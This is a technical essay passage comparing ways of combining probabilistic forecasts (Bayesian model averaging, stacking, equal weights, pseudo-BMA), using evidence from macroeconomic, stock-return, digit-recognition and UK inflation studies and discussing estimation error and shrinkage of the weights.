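In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano forecast seven US economic series jointly, one quarter ahead, from the start of 1966 to the third quarter of 2010. The series include output growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The study uses three kinds of model, all of which central banks also use. A vector autoregression predicts each series from recent values of all seven, and a dynamic factor model summarises a dozen series by a few common factors. A general equilibrium model derives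 forecasts from a theory of how households, firms and the central bank behave.

The table gives average log scores per quarter. The hindsight pool has a separate set of best weights for each period.

| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | −6.1065 | −7.1169 | −4.8089 | −9.0647 |
| General equilibrium model | −6.1866 | −7.3596 | −4.7604 | −8.9153 |
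| Vector autoregression | −6.2945 | −8.0163 | −4.4767 | −8.9459 |
| Equal weights | −5.8028 | −6.8530 | −4.4933 | −8.6604 |
| Best fixed pool in hindsight | −5.8008 | −6.8178 | −4.3879 | −8.6498 |

Over the 179 quarters, the equal pool's typical density at the outcome was 35 per cent higher than the factor model's. Choosing the weights with hindsight added only 0.002 per quarter to that lead. BMA gave the factor model essentially all the weight from the early 1970s on, and by the end the other two models had a combined weight of only about $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

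From 1985 to 2007, a calm period for the economy, one model, the vector autoregression, beat equal weights by 0.017 per quarter, or 1.5 in total over 92 quarters. BMA did not benefit because it had already converged on the factor model, which was the worst of the three in those years. A forecaster who followed BMA would have scored about 0.32 per quarter less than with equal weights, or 29 in total.

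Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, extended the record to 184 quarters and reported a real-time score for BMA:

| Forecast | When the weights were set | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed pool | Hindsight | −1036.58 |
| Equal weights | In advance | −1036.72 |
| Factor model alone | Hindsight | −1083.86 |
| BMA | Real time | −1084.96 |

BMA finished 1.10 behind the factor model, which is $\log 3$, the most it can lose to the best of three models that start with equal priors. It still finished 48 behind equal weights. Real-time stacking also did somewhat worse than equal weights, but much better than BMA. The best weights in hindsight were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, so equal weights happened to be very close to them.

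Amisano and Geweke also restarted BMA from equal weights in 1985. From then to the end of 2007, the restarted BMA scored −411.97, against −411.36 for equal weights, so most of BMA's poor performance in that period was due to the effect of pre-1985 data on its weights. The best fixed pool, chosen in hindsight, scored −402.62.

Much of the gain from pooling came in quarters that were hard to predict. The vector autoregression finished 86 behind the equal pool over the full record, but it lost more than that in the 50 quarters that the three models predicted worst. Over the other 134 quarters combined, it was ahead of the pool. A forecaster who compared the two during a quiet decade could easily have concluded that pooling did not help.

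How the researchers fitted the models mattered as much as how they combined them. Averaging over each model's uncertain parameters, instead of using only the most probable values, raised the three models' total scores by 75 on average. Pooling the models with equal weights raised the scores by another 64 on average. The study used revised economic data, not the figures available at the time, so all of its scores are probably higher than a central bank could have achieved.

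### Daily stock returns

Stock returns provide much longer records. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano forecast the daily return of the S&P 500 share index on 7,324 days between December 1976 and December 2005. They fitted six models to rolling samples of 1,250 days. The best single model, which lets volatility depend on recent returns and allows for occasional extreme moves, scored −9,317.50.

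The best fixed pool, with weights chosen in hindsight, scored −9,264.83 over 29 years. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights every day from past returns alone, the pool scored −9,267.82, only about 3 points lower. They did not report a score for BMA, but BMA can never score higher than the best model it averages, so the daily updated pool would have scored at least 49.7 points higher than BMA.

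Equal weights scored −9,265.62, slightly better than stacking in real time. The comparison favored equal weights because the equal pool contained only the three models selected in the hindsight pool. A forecaster in 1976 would not have known to leave out the other three, one of which scored more than 1,200 below the best model.

The total gain looks large because it is summed over a long record. The real-time pool's log score is higher than the best model's by an average of 0.0068 per day, which means its density at the observed outcome is typically about 0.7 per cent higher.

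Durham and Geweke (2014), in *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False*, ran a fairer test of equal weights. They used 42 models to forecast the same index on 4,596 days from 1992 to March 2010. The models fall into three groups, depending on whether they get information about volatility from daily returns, price movements within the day, or option prices. The scores below are relative to the worst model.

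| Forecast | When the weights were set | Log score above the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Real time | 238.38 |
| Equal weight for each group | In advance | 233.86 |
| Equal weight for each model | In advance | 231.03 |
| Best single model | Hindsight | 206.89 |
| BMA | Real time | 203.73 |

This is the clearest case in which stacking beat equal weights without hindsight. But its lead was only 7.4 points over 18 years, or 0.16 per cent in average density, and balancing the three groups alone accounted for more than a third of that lead. BMA finished 27 points behind equal weights, and always using the model with the best record so far did slightly worse than BMA.

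BMA's weight was mostly on option-price models in the 1990s and on within-day models from about 2001, then moved to the daily-return models for a year during the financial crisis. Durham and Geweke argue that such swings from one near-certainty to another undermine the assumption that one of the models is true. The stacking weights were fairly stable from 2001. By the end, 7 of the 42 models had positive weight, including the worst but not the best.

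Durham and Geweke estimated the models' parameters by maximum likelihood instead of averaging over a prior, so their version of BMA applies Bayes' rule to forecasts that are not fully Bayesian. They also found that improving the models helped more than improving the weights. Refining the basic within-day model raised its score by 207, and stacking all 42 models added another 31.

### Volatility models updated online

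Waxman and colleagues tested the fast online updates on 1,257 daily S&P 500 returns from 2015 to 2020. They took four families of volatility model and drew two random prior settings for each. The figures are average log scores per day over ten runs, with the standard learning rates:

| Method | Average log score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 3.04 | 0.24 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 3.25 | 0.13 |
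| Soft-Bayes | 3.30 | 0.13 |
| Online Newton step | 3.30 | 0.13 |
| Best fixed pool in hindsight | 3.30 | 0.12 |

The gap of 0.26 per day between BMA and the Newton step is more than thirty times the gap between BMA and stacking in Durham and Geweke's study of the same index. The candidate models probably account for much of the difference. With eight models, BMA can finish at most $\log 8 = 2.1$ behind the best one over the whole record, or less than 0.002 per day. So unless rounding errors interfered, no single model in a typical run did noticeably better than BMA's 3.04.

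Waxman and colleagues then drew 25 settings from each family, 100 models in all, and ran the test three times. BMA's median score rose to 3.44, higher than any method had scored with the pools of eight. Exponentiated gradient and the Newton step scored 3.46. Adding candidates raised BMA's score more than switching to stacking had, and stacking's advantage nearly vanished once the list contained some good models. The remaining lead of 0.02 is weak evidence that stacking is better, since there were only three runs and no spread was reported.

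Soft-Bayes scored 3.31 with 100 models, well below BMA. Waxman and colleagues suggest that about a thousand outcomes are too few for it to sort through so many models, because its protection against extreme densities makes it somewhat slower. They also raised exponentiated gradient's learning rate tenfold for this test, citing the theory on how the best rate grows with the number of models. Under that theory, the increase should be much smaller, because the best rate depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

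The learning rate also mattered in the eight-model test. Exponentiated gradient beat BMA at only two of the five rates tried, the standard 0.01 and 0.1. It scored 2.78 at a rate of 1, and 2.98 and 2.86 at the two slowest rates. The Newton step beat BMA at all five settings, which is consistent with Waxman and colleagues' description of performance as largely comparable across rates.

Waxman and colleagues did not test equal weights, but their slowest rate, 0.0001, approximates them because the weights hardly move from an equal start in 1,257 steps. Equal weights would therefore have scored roughly 2.86. That is below BMA's 3.04, although the scores vary so much between runs that the order could be due to chance. It makes sense that equal weights would do badly here, since random prior settings can produce some very poor models, whereas the three models in the macroeconomic studies were all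 well-established designs.

### Recognising digits

Waxman and colleagues also tested the methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by combining several small Bayesian neural networks. For each image, every network gave a probability to each possible digit before receiving the correct answer. The test used 2,000 images and five orderings of the data. The average log scores were −0.932 for BMA, −0.847 for Soft-Bayes and −0.843 for the best fixed pool in hindsight.

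The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct digit was 0.39 for BMA and 0.43 for Soft-Bayes. Both are low for this task because the networks were still learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the rules would compare on fully trained networks. The difference between BMA and Soft-Bayes is about four times the standard deviation across runs, so it is more reliable than most of the differences between online methods.

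Exponentiated gradient at its slowest rate, which again approximates equal weights, scored −0.865 here. Equal weights would therefore have captured about three quarters of the possible gain over BMA. Badly chosen rates could still produce worse scores than BMA. Exponentiated gradient scored −1.012 at its fastest rate, and the Newton step scored −0.948 at its most extreme setting.

### The gains on a common scale

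Dividing each difference by the number of outcomes makes the studies on real data easier to compare. A positive figure means a higher log score per outcome than BMA's.

| Data and models | Stacking minus BMA | Equal weights minus BMA |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 3 models (Amisano and Geweke) | A little less than for equal weights | 0.26 |
| Stock returns, 6 models (Geweke and Amisano) | At least 0.007 | No fair test |
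| Stock returns, 42 models (Durham and Geweke) | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Stock returns, 8 models (Waxman and colleagues) | 0.26 for the Newton step | About −0.18 |
| Stock returns, 100 models (Waxman and colleagues) | 0.02 for the Newton step, −0.13 for Soft-Bayes | Not tested |
| Digits (Waxman and colleagues) | 0.085 for Soft-Bayes | About 0.07 |

The macroeconomic figure covers seven series at once, so it comes to about 0.04 per series. In every row, at least one form of stacking beat BMA without using hindsight, and the same was true in most of the experiments with drifting data. The evidence that stacking beats equal weights is much weaker. The only support is a small gain in Durham and Geweke's study and indirect evidence from Waxman and colleagues, while the macroeconomic result favors equal weights.

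These studies are not fully independent of one another. John Geweke co-wrote all four of the papers on the US economy and on stock returns up to 2010, and helped develop the pooling method they recommend. The two macroeconomic papers use the same kinds of model on almost the same quarters, and the two long stock-return records share 14 years. Yao and colleagues also tested their own proposals, as did Waxman and colleagues. Researchers testing their own methods may unintentionally choose candidates and settings that favour those methods. Still, Amisano and Geweke reported that equal weights beat their own optimised weights, and Waxman and colleagues reported that Soft-Bayes failed with 100 models.

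Nearly all these comparisons use the log score, which stacking maximises, and this may also bias the results. BMA's weights depend on the same scores, and its guarantee against the best model is about log scores too, so the choice is less unfair to BMA. A more serious limitation is that a forecaster may care about something else, such as the accuracy of the central forecast. The little evidence on central forecasts also favours stacking when no model is true. In the simulation with data centred on 3.4, Yao and colleagues found a lower squared error for stacking than for BMA, and Clarke's regressions gave a similar result when the true model was missing from the list.

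### Inflation forecasts judged by calibration

Hall and Mitchell judged their pools of UK inflation forecasts by calibration, using the Anderson-Darling statistic. The statistic measures how far the outcomes depart from an even spread across the forecast distributions. Lower values are better, and values above 2.5 indicate poor calibration at the 5 per cent significance level.

The best weights reported earlier for the Bank of England, the National Institute and the past-inflation benchmark were chosen with hindsight. For the 27 quarters from late 1997 to mid-2004, Hall and Mitchell also set the weights in real time. Since the forecasts were for a year ahead, they could base each set of weights only on outcomes from at least five quarters earlier.

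| Forecast | Anderson-Darling statistic |
|---|---|
| Pool with weights chosen for calibration | 0.526 |
| Bank of England alone | 0.675 |
| Equal weights on all three | 1.425 |
| Benchmark alone | 1.762 |
| National Institute alone | 4.181 |

Equal weights did worse than the Bank alone, so combining forecasts does not always help. Over the full record of 42 quarters, an equal pool of the Bank and the Institute did worse than either forecaster alone, with a statistic of 3.813 compared with 1.722 for the Bank and 3.350 for the Institute. The Institute had overstated the uncertainty by relying on its forecast errors since 1982, a period that included much more volatile inflation. Pooling cannot correct that fault, because a linear pool's variance is never less than the weighted average of its members' variances.

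The chosen weights avoided the problem, but their advantage over the Bank is too small to mean much. The statistic averages 1 for perfectly calibrated, independent forecasts, and both the pool and the Bank were below 1. The year-ahead forecasts also overlap, so 27 quarters provide less information than 27 separate tests would.

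## Estimation error in the weights: short records, many models and equal weights

Stacking $K$ models involves choosing $K-1$ free weights to maximise the pool's score on past outcomes. Like any empirical Bayes estimate, the weights partly fit chance patterns in the record, so the pool's score on those same outcomes is too optimistic. Neither BMA with fixed priors nor an equal pool fits weights by maximisation.

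### How much the fitting costs

For two models, the cost follows from the curvature of the stacking objective. Let $w^*$ be the long-run best weight on the first model, and suppose it lies strictly between 0 and 1. As in the online Newton step, let $s_t = [p_1(y_t)-p_2(y_t)]/q(y_t)$ be the slope of the log score for outcome $t$, here taken at $w^*$, where $q$ is the pool's density. The slopes average zero in the long run, because $w^*$ is the best weight, and the second derivative is $-s_t^2$. Write $I$ for the long-run average of $s_t^2$. Near $w^*$, the total score after $T$ outcomes is then roughly a constant plus

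$$(w-w^*)\sum_t s_t - \frac{TI}{2}(w-w^*)^2.$$

This is highest at $\hat w = w^* + \sum_t s_t/(TI)$. If the slopes on different dates are uncorrelated, their sum has variance $TI$, so $\hat w$ has variance $1/(TI)$. An error in the weight lowers the expected score of a new outcome by $\tfrac{I}{2}(\hat w-w^*)^2$, which averages

$$\frac{I}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{TI} = \frac{1}{2T}.$$

The curvature $I$ cancels out of the expected loss from estimating the weight. When the models are similar, $I$ is small, so the weight is hard to estimate, but an error in it also does less harm to the combined forecast.

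Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6 and two models forecast 0.8 and 0.4. Then $I$ is 0.67, and after 100 days the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.12. If the models forecast 0.65 and 0.55 instead, $I$ falls to 0.04 and the standard deviation rises to 0.49, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on the weight. The data then provide almost no information about the weight. But putting all the weight on either of these two models loses only about 0.005 a day, which is also the average daily loss from estimating the weight for the first pair.

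For $K$ models whose best weights are all positive, estimating the weights from $T$ outcomes causes an average loss of about $(K-1)/(2T)$ per new outcome. With ten models and 50 outcomes, the loss is 0.09, as large as many of the gains from stacking on real data. With 500 outcomes, it is 0.009. The loss is usually smaller when the best weights of some models are zero, because the estimated weights cannot be negative.

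In an example from Haines and Goold, pooling improved the forecasts even though the weights were very uncertain. The weights were set from only 33 outcomes. The two models assume a constant chance of success, one with a prior that favours low values and the other with a prior that favours high ones. With a uniform prior on the weights, the first model's weight has a posterior mean of 0.52 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.79. On 33 further outcomes, the pool scored −23.06 with the mean weights and −23.07 with the maximising weights. The models alone did worse, scoring −29.37 and −25.5.

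Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, prove a general result for large sample sizes $n$. Replacing the best weights with estimated ones changes the expected score by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while errors in the models' own parameters have an effect of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best weights maximise the pool's score, so small errors in them change that score roughly in proportion to the square of the error. Each model's parameters maximise that model's score instead, so small errors in them change the pool's score roughly in proportion to the error itself. In simulations with 500 to 2,000 observations, pools with estimated weights did about as well as pools with the best weights.

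### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists use the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the finding that equal weights often match or beat weights chosen to be optimal. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) traces much of the evidence to James Stock and Mark Watson, who compared ways of weighting point forecasts in 2004. The best schemes often used the data little or not at all.

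The standard explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased whenever the best weights are unequal, but they have no variance. For two models, their expected loss per outcome is about $\tfrac{I}{2}(w^*-\tfrac12)^2$, against $1/(2T)$ for estimated weights. Estimation therefore pays on average only when

$$T > \frac{1}{I\,(w^*-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

If one model gives a 0.8 chance of rain, another gives 0.4, and the true chance is 0.64, the best weight on the first model is 0.6. The forecaster needs about 150 days of data before the estimated weight does better than equal weights. If the true chance is 0.76, the best weight is 0.9 and ten days are enough.

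Much therefore depends on how close the best weights are to equal. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are exactly optimal, mainly that every forecast has the same expected accuracy. The result covers a family of scores that excludes the log score. The paper also argues that equal accuracy is a plausible default when the record is short. In Amisano and Geweke's macroeconomic record, the best fixed weights beat equal ones by only 0.14 in total, far less than the expected loss from estimating them.

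The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that Gerda Claeskens and colleagues showed that a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased and more variable when its weights are random rather than fixed. It also reports that Graham Elliott calculated limits on how much optimal weights can gain over equal ones, and found the gains often too small to make up for estimation error.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute much of the puzzle to the tests that researchers use to compare combinations. Near the best weights, the difference in score depends on the square of the difference in weights, so noise can easily hide it. In a simulation where the best weight was 0.25, with fewer than 1,000 observations split equally between fitting and evaluation, the usual test showed equal weights to be inferior less than half the time. In another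 case, with 5,000 observations and a best weight closer to equal, the usual test on log scores never detected the difference, while a corrected version detected it 69 per cent of the time.

A study may fail to show that estimated weights are better because its tests have low power, but the bias-variance account is still needed to explain why equal weights do better on average.

That account doesn't explain every result. Frazier and colleagues combined two volatility models for daily S&P 500 returns, fitting them on 3,783 days to the end of 2004 and testing them on the next 3,772. The average log score was 3.3481 with equal weights and 3.3459 with optimised ones. (The paper labels these as training scores, but they are presumably test scores, because weights that maximise the training score cannot score below equal weights on the same data.) Over the whole test period, equal weights scored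 about 8 points higher. By the calculation above, estimating one weight from that many days should lower the total by only about half a point. The rest could easily be due to chance, as their own test confirms, or to a change in the best weight after 2004.

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) found that equal weights did well on average for three forecasters but had no bound on the worst case. Weighting each forecaster in inverse proportion to its recent error, a rule that goes back to Bates and Granger, lowered the average error and cut the worst case from 9.7 to 2.8 per cent. These weights were almost equal nearly everywhere, except where one forecaster was clearly better. The evidence covers only point forecasts, but I would expect similarly cautious weights to work for density forecasts.

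### Too few observations for leave-one-out

The calculation so far takes the predictive densities as given, but in small samples their leave-one-out estimates can be wrong. The earlier warning about samples with fewer than about five observations per parameter comes from a test by Yao and colleagues, who compared each regression's average leave-one-out score with its score on 200 new observations, using samples of 30 to 200 observations. By this rule, a regression with 20 coefficients would need at least 100 observations.

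The error also depended on the complexity of the model, so it can favour some models over others. An error that was the same for every model would do little harm to the weights. Yao and colleagues left correcting this small-sample behaviour to future research, and noted that performance improves quickly as the sample grows.

### Priors and shrinkage

A forecaster can steady the weights by putting a prior on them. A symmetric Dirichlet prior has density proportional to $\prod_k w_k^{a-1}$, and it changes the stacking objective to

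$$\sum_{t} \log \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_t\mid\text{past}) + (a-1)\sum_k \log w_k.$$

With $a$ above one, the added term falls to minus infinity as any weight approaches zero and is highest at equal weights. The objective stays concave. The EM update for the weights becomes

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_t r_{tk} + a - 1}{T + K(a-1)},$$

where $r_{tk}$ is model $k$'s share of the pool's density at outcome $t$. The prior acts like $K(a-1)$ extra outcomes for which all the models deserve equal credit, so its influence fades as the record grows.

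Suppose the record is a single outcome, to which model A gave a probability of 0.8 and model B 0.1. Ordinary stacking puts all the weight on A. Maximising the posterior under a symmetric Dirichlet prior with $a=2$ gives A a weight of 0.65. With a uniform prior, $a=1$, the posterior maximum still puts all the weight on A, but averaging over the posterior gives A a weight of 0.63.

When there are many models and most are probably useless, equal weights are a poor target to shrink towards. Yao and colleagues suggest a prior that favours sparse weights, such as a Dirichlet with parameter $a$ below one. With this prior, the objective rises to infinity as a weight approaches zero, so the forecaster has to average over the posterior instead of maximising the objective.

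A more direct method is to move the estimated weights part of the way to equal ones, using $(1-\lambda)\hat w_k + \lambda/K$. For two models, the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest expected loss is

$$\lambda = \frac{V}{V + (w^*-\tfrac12)^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of $\hat w$. At the break-even point of 150 days in the rain example, $\lambda$ is one half, and the compromise has half the expected loss of either set of weights. The difficulty is that $w^*$ is unknown, so in practice the forecaster has to choose $\lambda$ by judgement or on further held-out data.

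A penalty on $\sum_k w_k^2$ has a similar effect, since this sum is smallest when the weights are equal. *Towards a Probabilistic Fusion Approach for Robust Battery Prognostics* (2024) includes such a term in the stacking objective to prevent overfitting. The term has a plus sign in the paper's formula, but it needs a minus sign to act as a penalty, because the objective is maximised and a positive multiple of the sum would reward unequal weights.

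*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the weight from a short series. The training data are simulated series that mix two standard forecasting models in known random proportions.

### Pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+

Pseudo-BMA avoids the maximisation altogether. Let $z_i^k = \log p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ be model $k$'s leave-one-out log score for observation $i$. The weights are

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i z_i^k\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\sum_i z_i^j\big)}.$$

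This formula treats the total scores as exact, although another sample from the same process could easily reverse a small lead. Pseudo-BMA+, the softened form in the earlier simulations, allows for that by reweighting the observations with the Bayesian bootstrap. Each draw $b$ gives them random shares $\alpha_{1,b},\dots,\alpha_{n,b}$, uniformly over all sets of shares that sum to one, and the final weights average over $B$ draws:

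$$w_{k,b} = \frac{\exp\big(n\sum_i \alpha_{i,b}\, z_i^k\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(n\sum_i \alpha_{i,b}\, z_i^j\big)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{k,b}.$$

Yao and colleagues also considered a normal approximation to the uncertainty, but expected the bootstrap to work better because the individual scores are often highly skewed.

In the earlier record of 100 days, 60 of them wet, pseudo-BMA and BMA both give a weight of 0.09 to the model that forecasts a 0.8 probability of rain. The weights match because neither rain model has parameters to estimate. In pseudo-BMA+, the log odds for that model average −2.4 across draws, with a standard deviation of nearly 9, and its average weight is about 0.40, much closer to stacking's 0.50.

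The bootstrap delays the concentration of the weights but doesn't prevent it. The average log odds grow in proportion to $n$ and their spread only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so after 10,000 such days the same model's weight is below 0.01. Like BMA, pseudo-BMA+ doesn't give a model more weight for complementing the others. Yao and colleagues recommend it as a substitute for stacking that needs less computation, or as a starting point when searching for stacking weights.

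### Fitting one larger model

Like Gelman, Yao and colleagues would rather fit one larger model where that is feasible. The most obvious such model is a joint mixture. In their simulation with three one-predictor regressions and at most 50 observations, the mixture forecast worse than stacking and pseudo-BMA+ in every case. A mixture is hard to estimate without a strong prior when there are so few observations and the components are so similar.

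The test provides little evidence about larger models in general. The outcome depended on all three predictors added together, which no mixture of the three regressions can represent. The comparison left out the natural larger model, a single regression with all three predictors.

With long records the ranking can reverse. Zischke and colleagues prove that, with enough data, joint fitting gives a better expected score than two-step fitting, provided the two procedures converge to different parameters. They fitted a pool of two simple models to 7,306 daily S&P 500 returns and forecast the next 1,259. The average log score was 3.289 with joint fitting and 3.186 with two-step fitting, so the typical density assigned to the observed returns was about 11 per cent higher with joint fitting.

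One of those models had a constant variance and the other a constant mean, so joint fitting had a lot of room to improve both. With the better volatility models of Frazier and colleagues, joint fitting scored 3.3596, only about 1 per cent better in density than either two-step pool. Both studies used maximum likelihood. Joint fitting is at least worth trying with thousands of observations and few parameters, but with 50 observations stacking is probably better.

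### Guarantees for large samples

The usual Bayesian justification for leave-one-out stacking is Le and Clarke's convergence result, which covers both squared error and the log score. But Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, point out that the convergence holds under the forecaster's own posterior distribution for the outcomes, which may differ from the distribution that generates them.

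Zulj and colleagues prove a guarantee under the generating distribution, called an oracle property:

$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\inf_w L(w)} \to 1 \quad \text{in probability},$$

where $L(w)$ is the squared distance between the combined estimate and the true means. In large samples, the stacked estimate does as well as the best combination that anyone could have chosen with knowledge of the truth.

The theorem covers linear regressions with normal priors centred on zero and an error variance that is known or held fixed. The errors need bounded fourth moments, and no single observation may have too much influence on a fit. The error of even the best combination must also keep growing fast enough as data accumulate, which rules out lists that contain the true model. For logistic regression, the corresponding result assumes a convergence rate that nobody had proved for misspecified Bayesian models of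 this kind.

In simulations with 50 and 100 observations, stacking did as well as or better than the model with the best cross-validation score. It helped most when the data were few and noisy. The candidate models differed only in their priors, so this was a mild test.

*Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking* (2024) extends the theory to weights that vary with the inputs, which include constant weights as a special case. It shows that the expected loss is at most a constant multiple of the loss under the best such weights, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows. Because of the constant, the ratio of the two losses need not approach one. This result too concerns point predictions. For the log score, the closest counterpart is a theorem by Zischke and colleagues, which requires a unique set of best weights and independent information about each weight. Duplicate models violate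 these conditions, even though they do not harm the forecast.

### The missing uncertainty

A common objection to stacking is that its weights are not probabilities of hypotheses, which scientists usually want. The standard calculation also gives no margin of error for the weights.

Stacking can make a coefficient look more certain than the data allow. Yao and colleagues averaged 48 regressions of US Senate voting data, with 94 observations, to compare two highly correlated explanations of how voters choose. One is that voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. Stacking gave almost no weight to any regression that included the variable for this closeness, so the variable's averaged coefficient was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00. BMA gave −0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.95. The 94 observations are too few to determine the coefficient to two decimal places.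 The stacking result means only that regressions with this variable did not improve the pool.

When no candidate model is true, BMA does not supply those probabilities either. Zulj and colleagues cite Clyde and Iversen's argument that even assigning prior probabilities to the models is then no longer reasonable.

Second, a forecaster can report uncertainty about stacking weights by sampling them from a posterior, as Haines and Goold did to get their interval of 0.22 to 0.79. That interval describes the best mixture and does not give the probability that either model is true. But in the voting example, sampling the weights would have given the neglected regressions some weight in the pool and the coefficient some spread.
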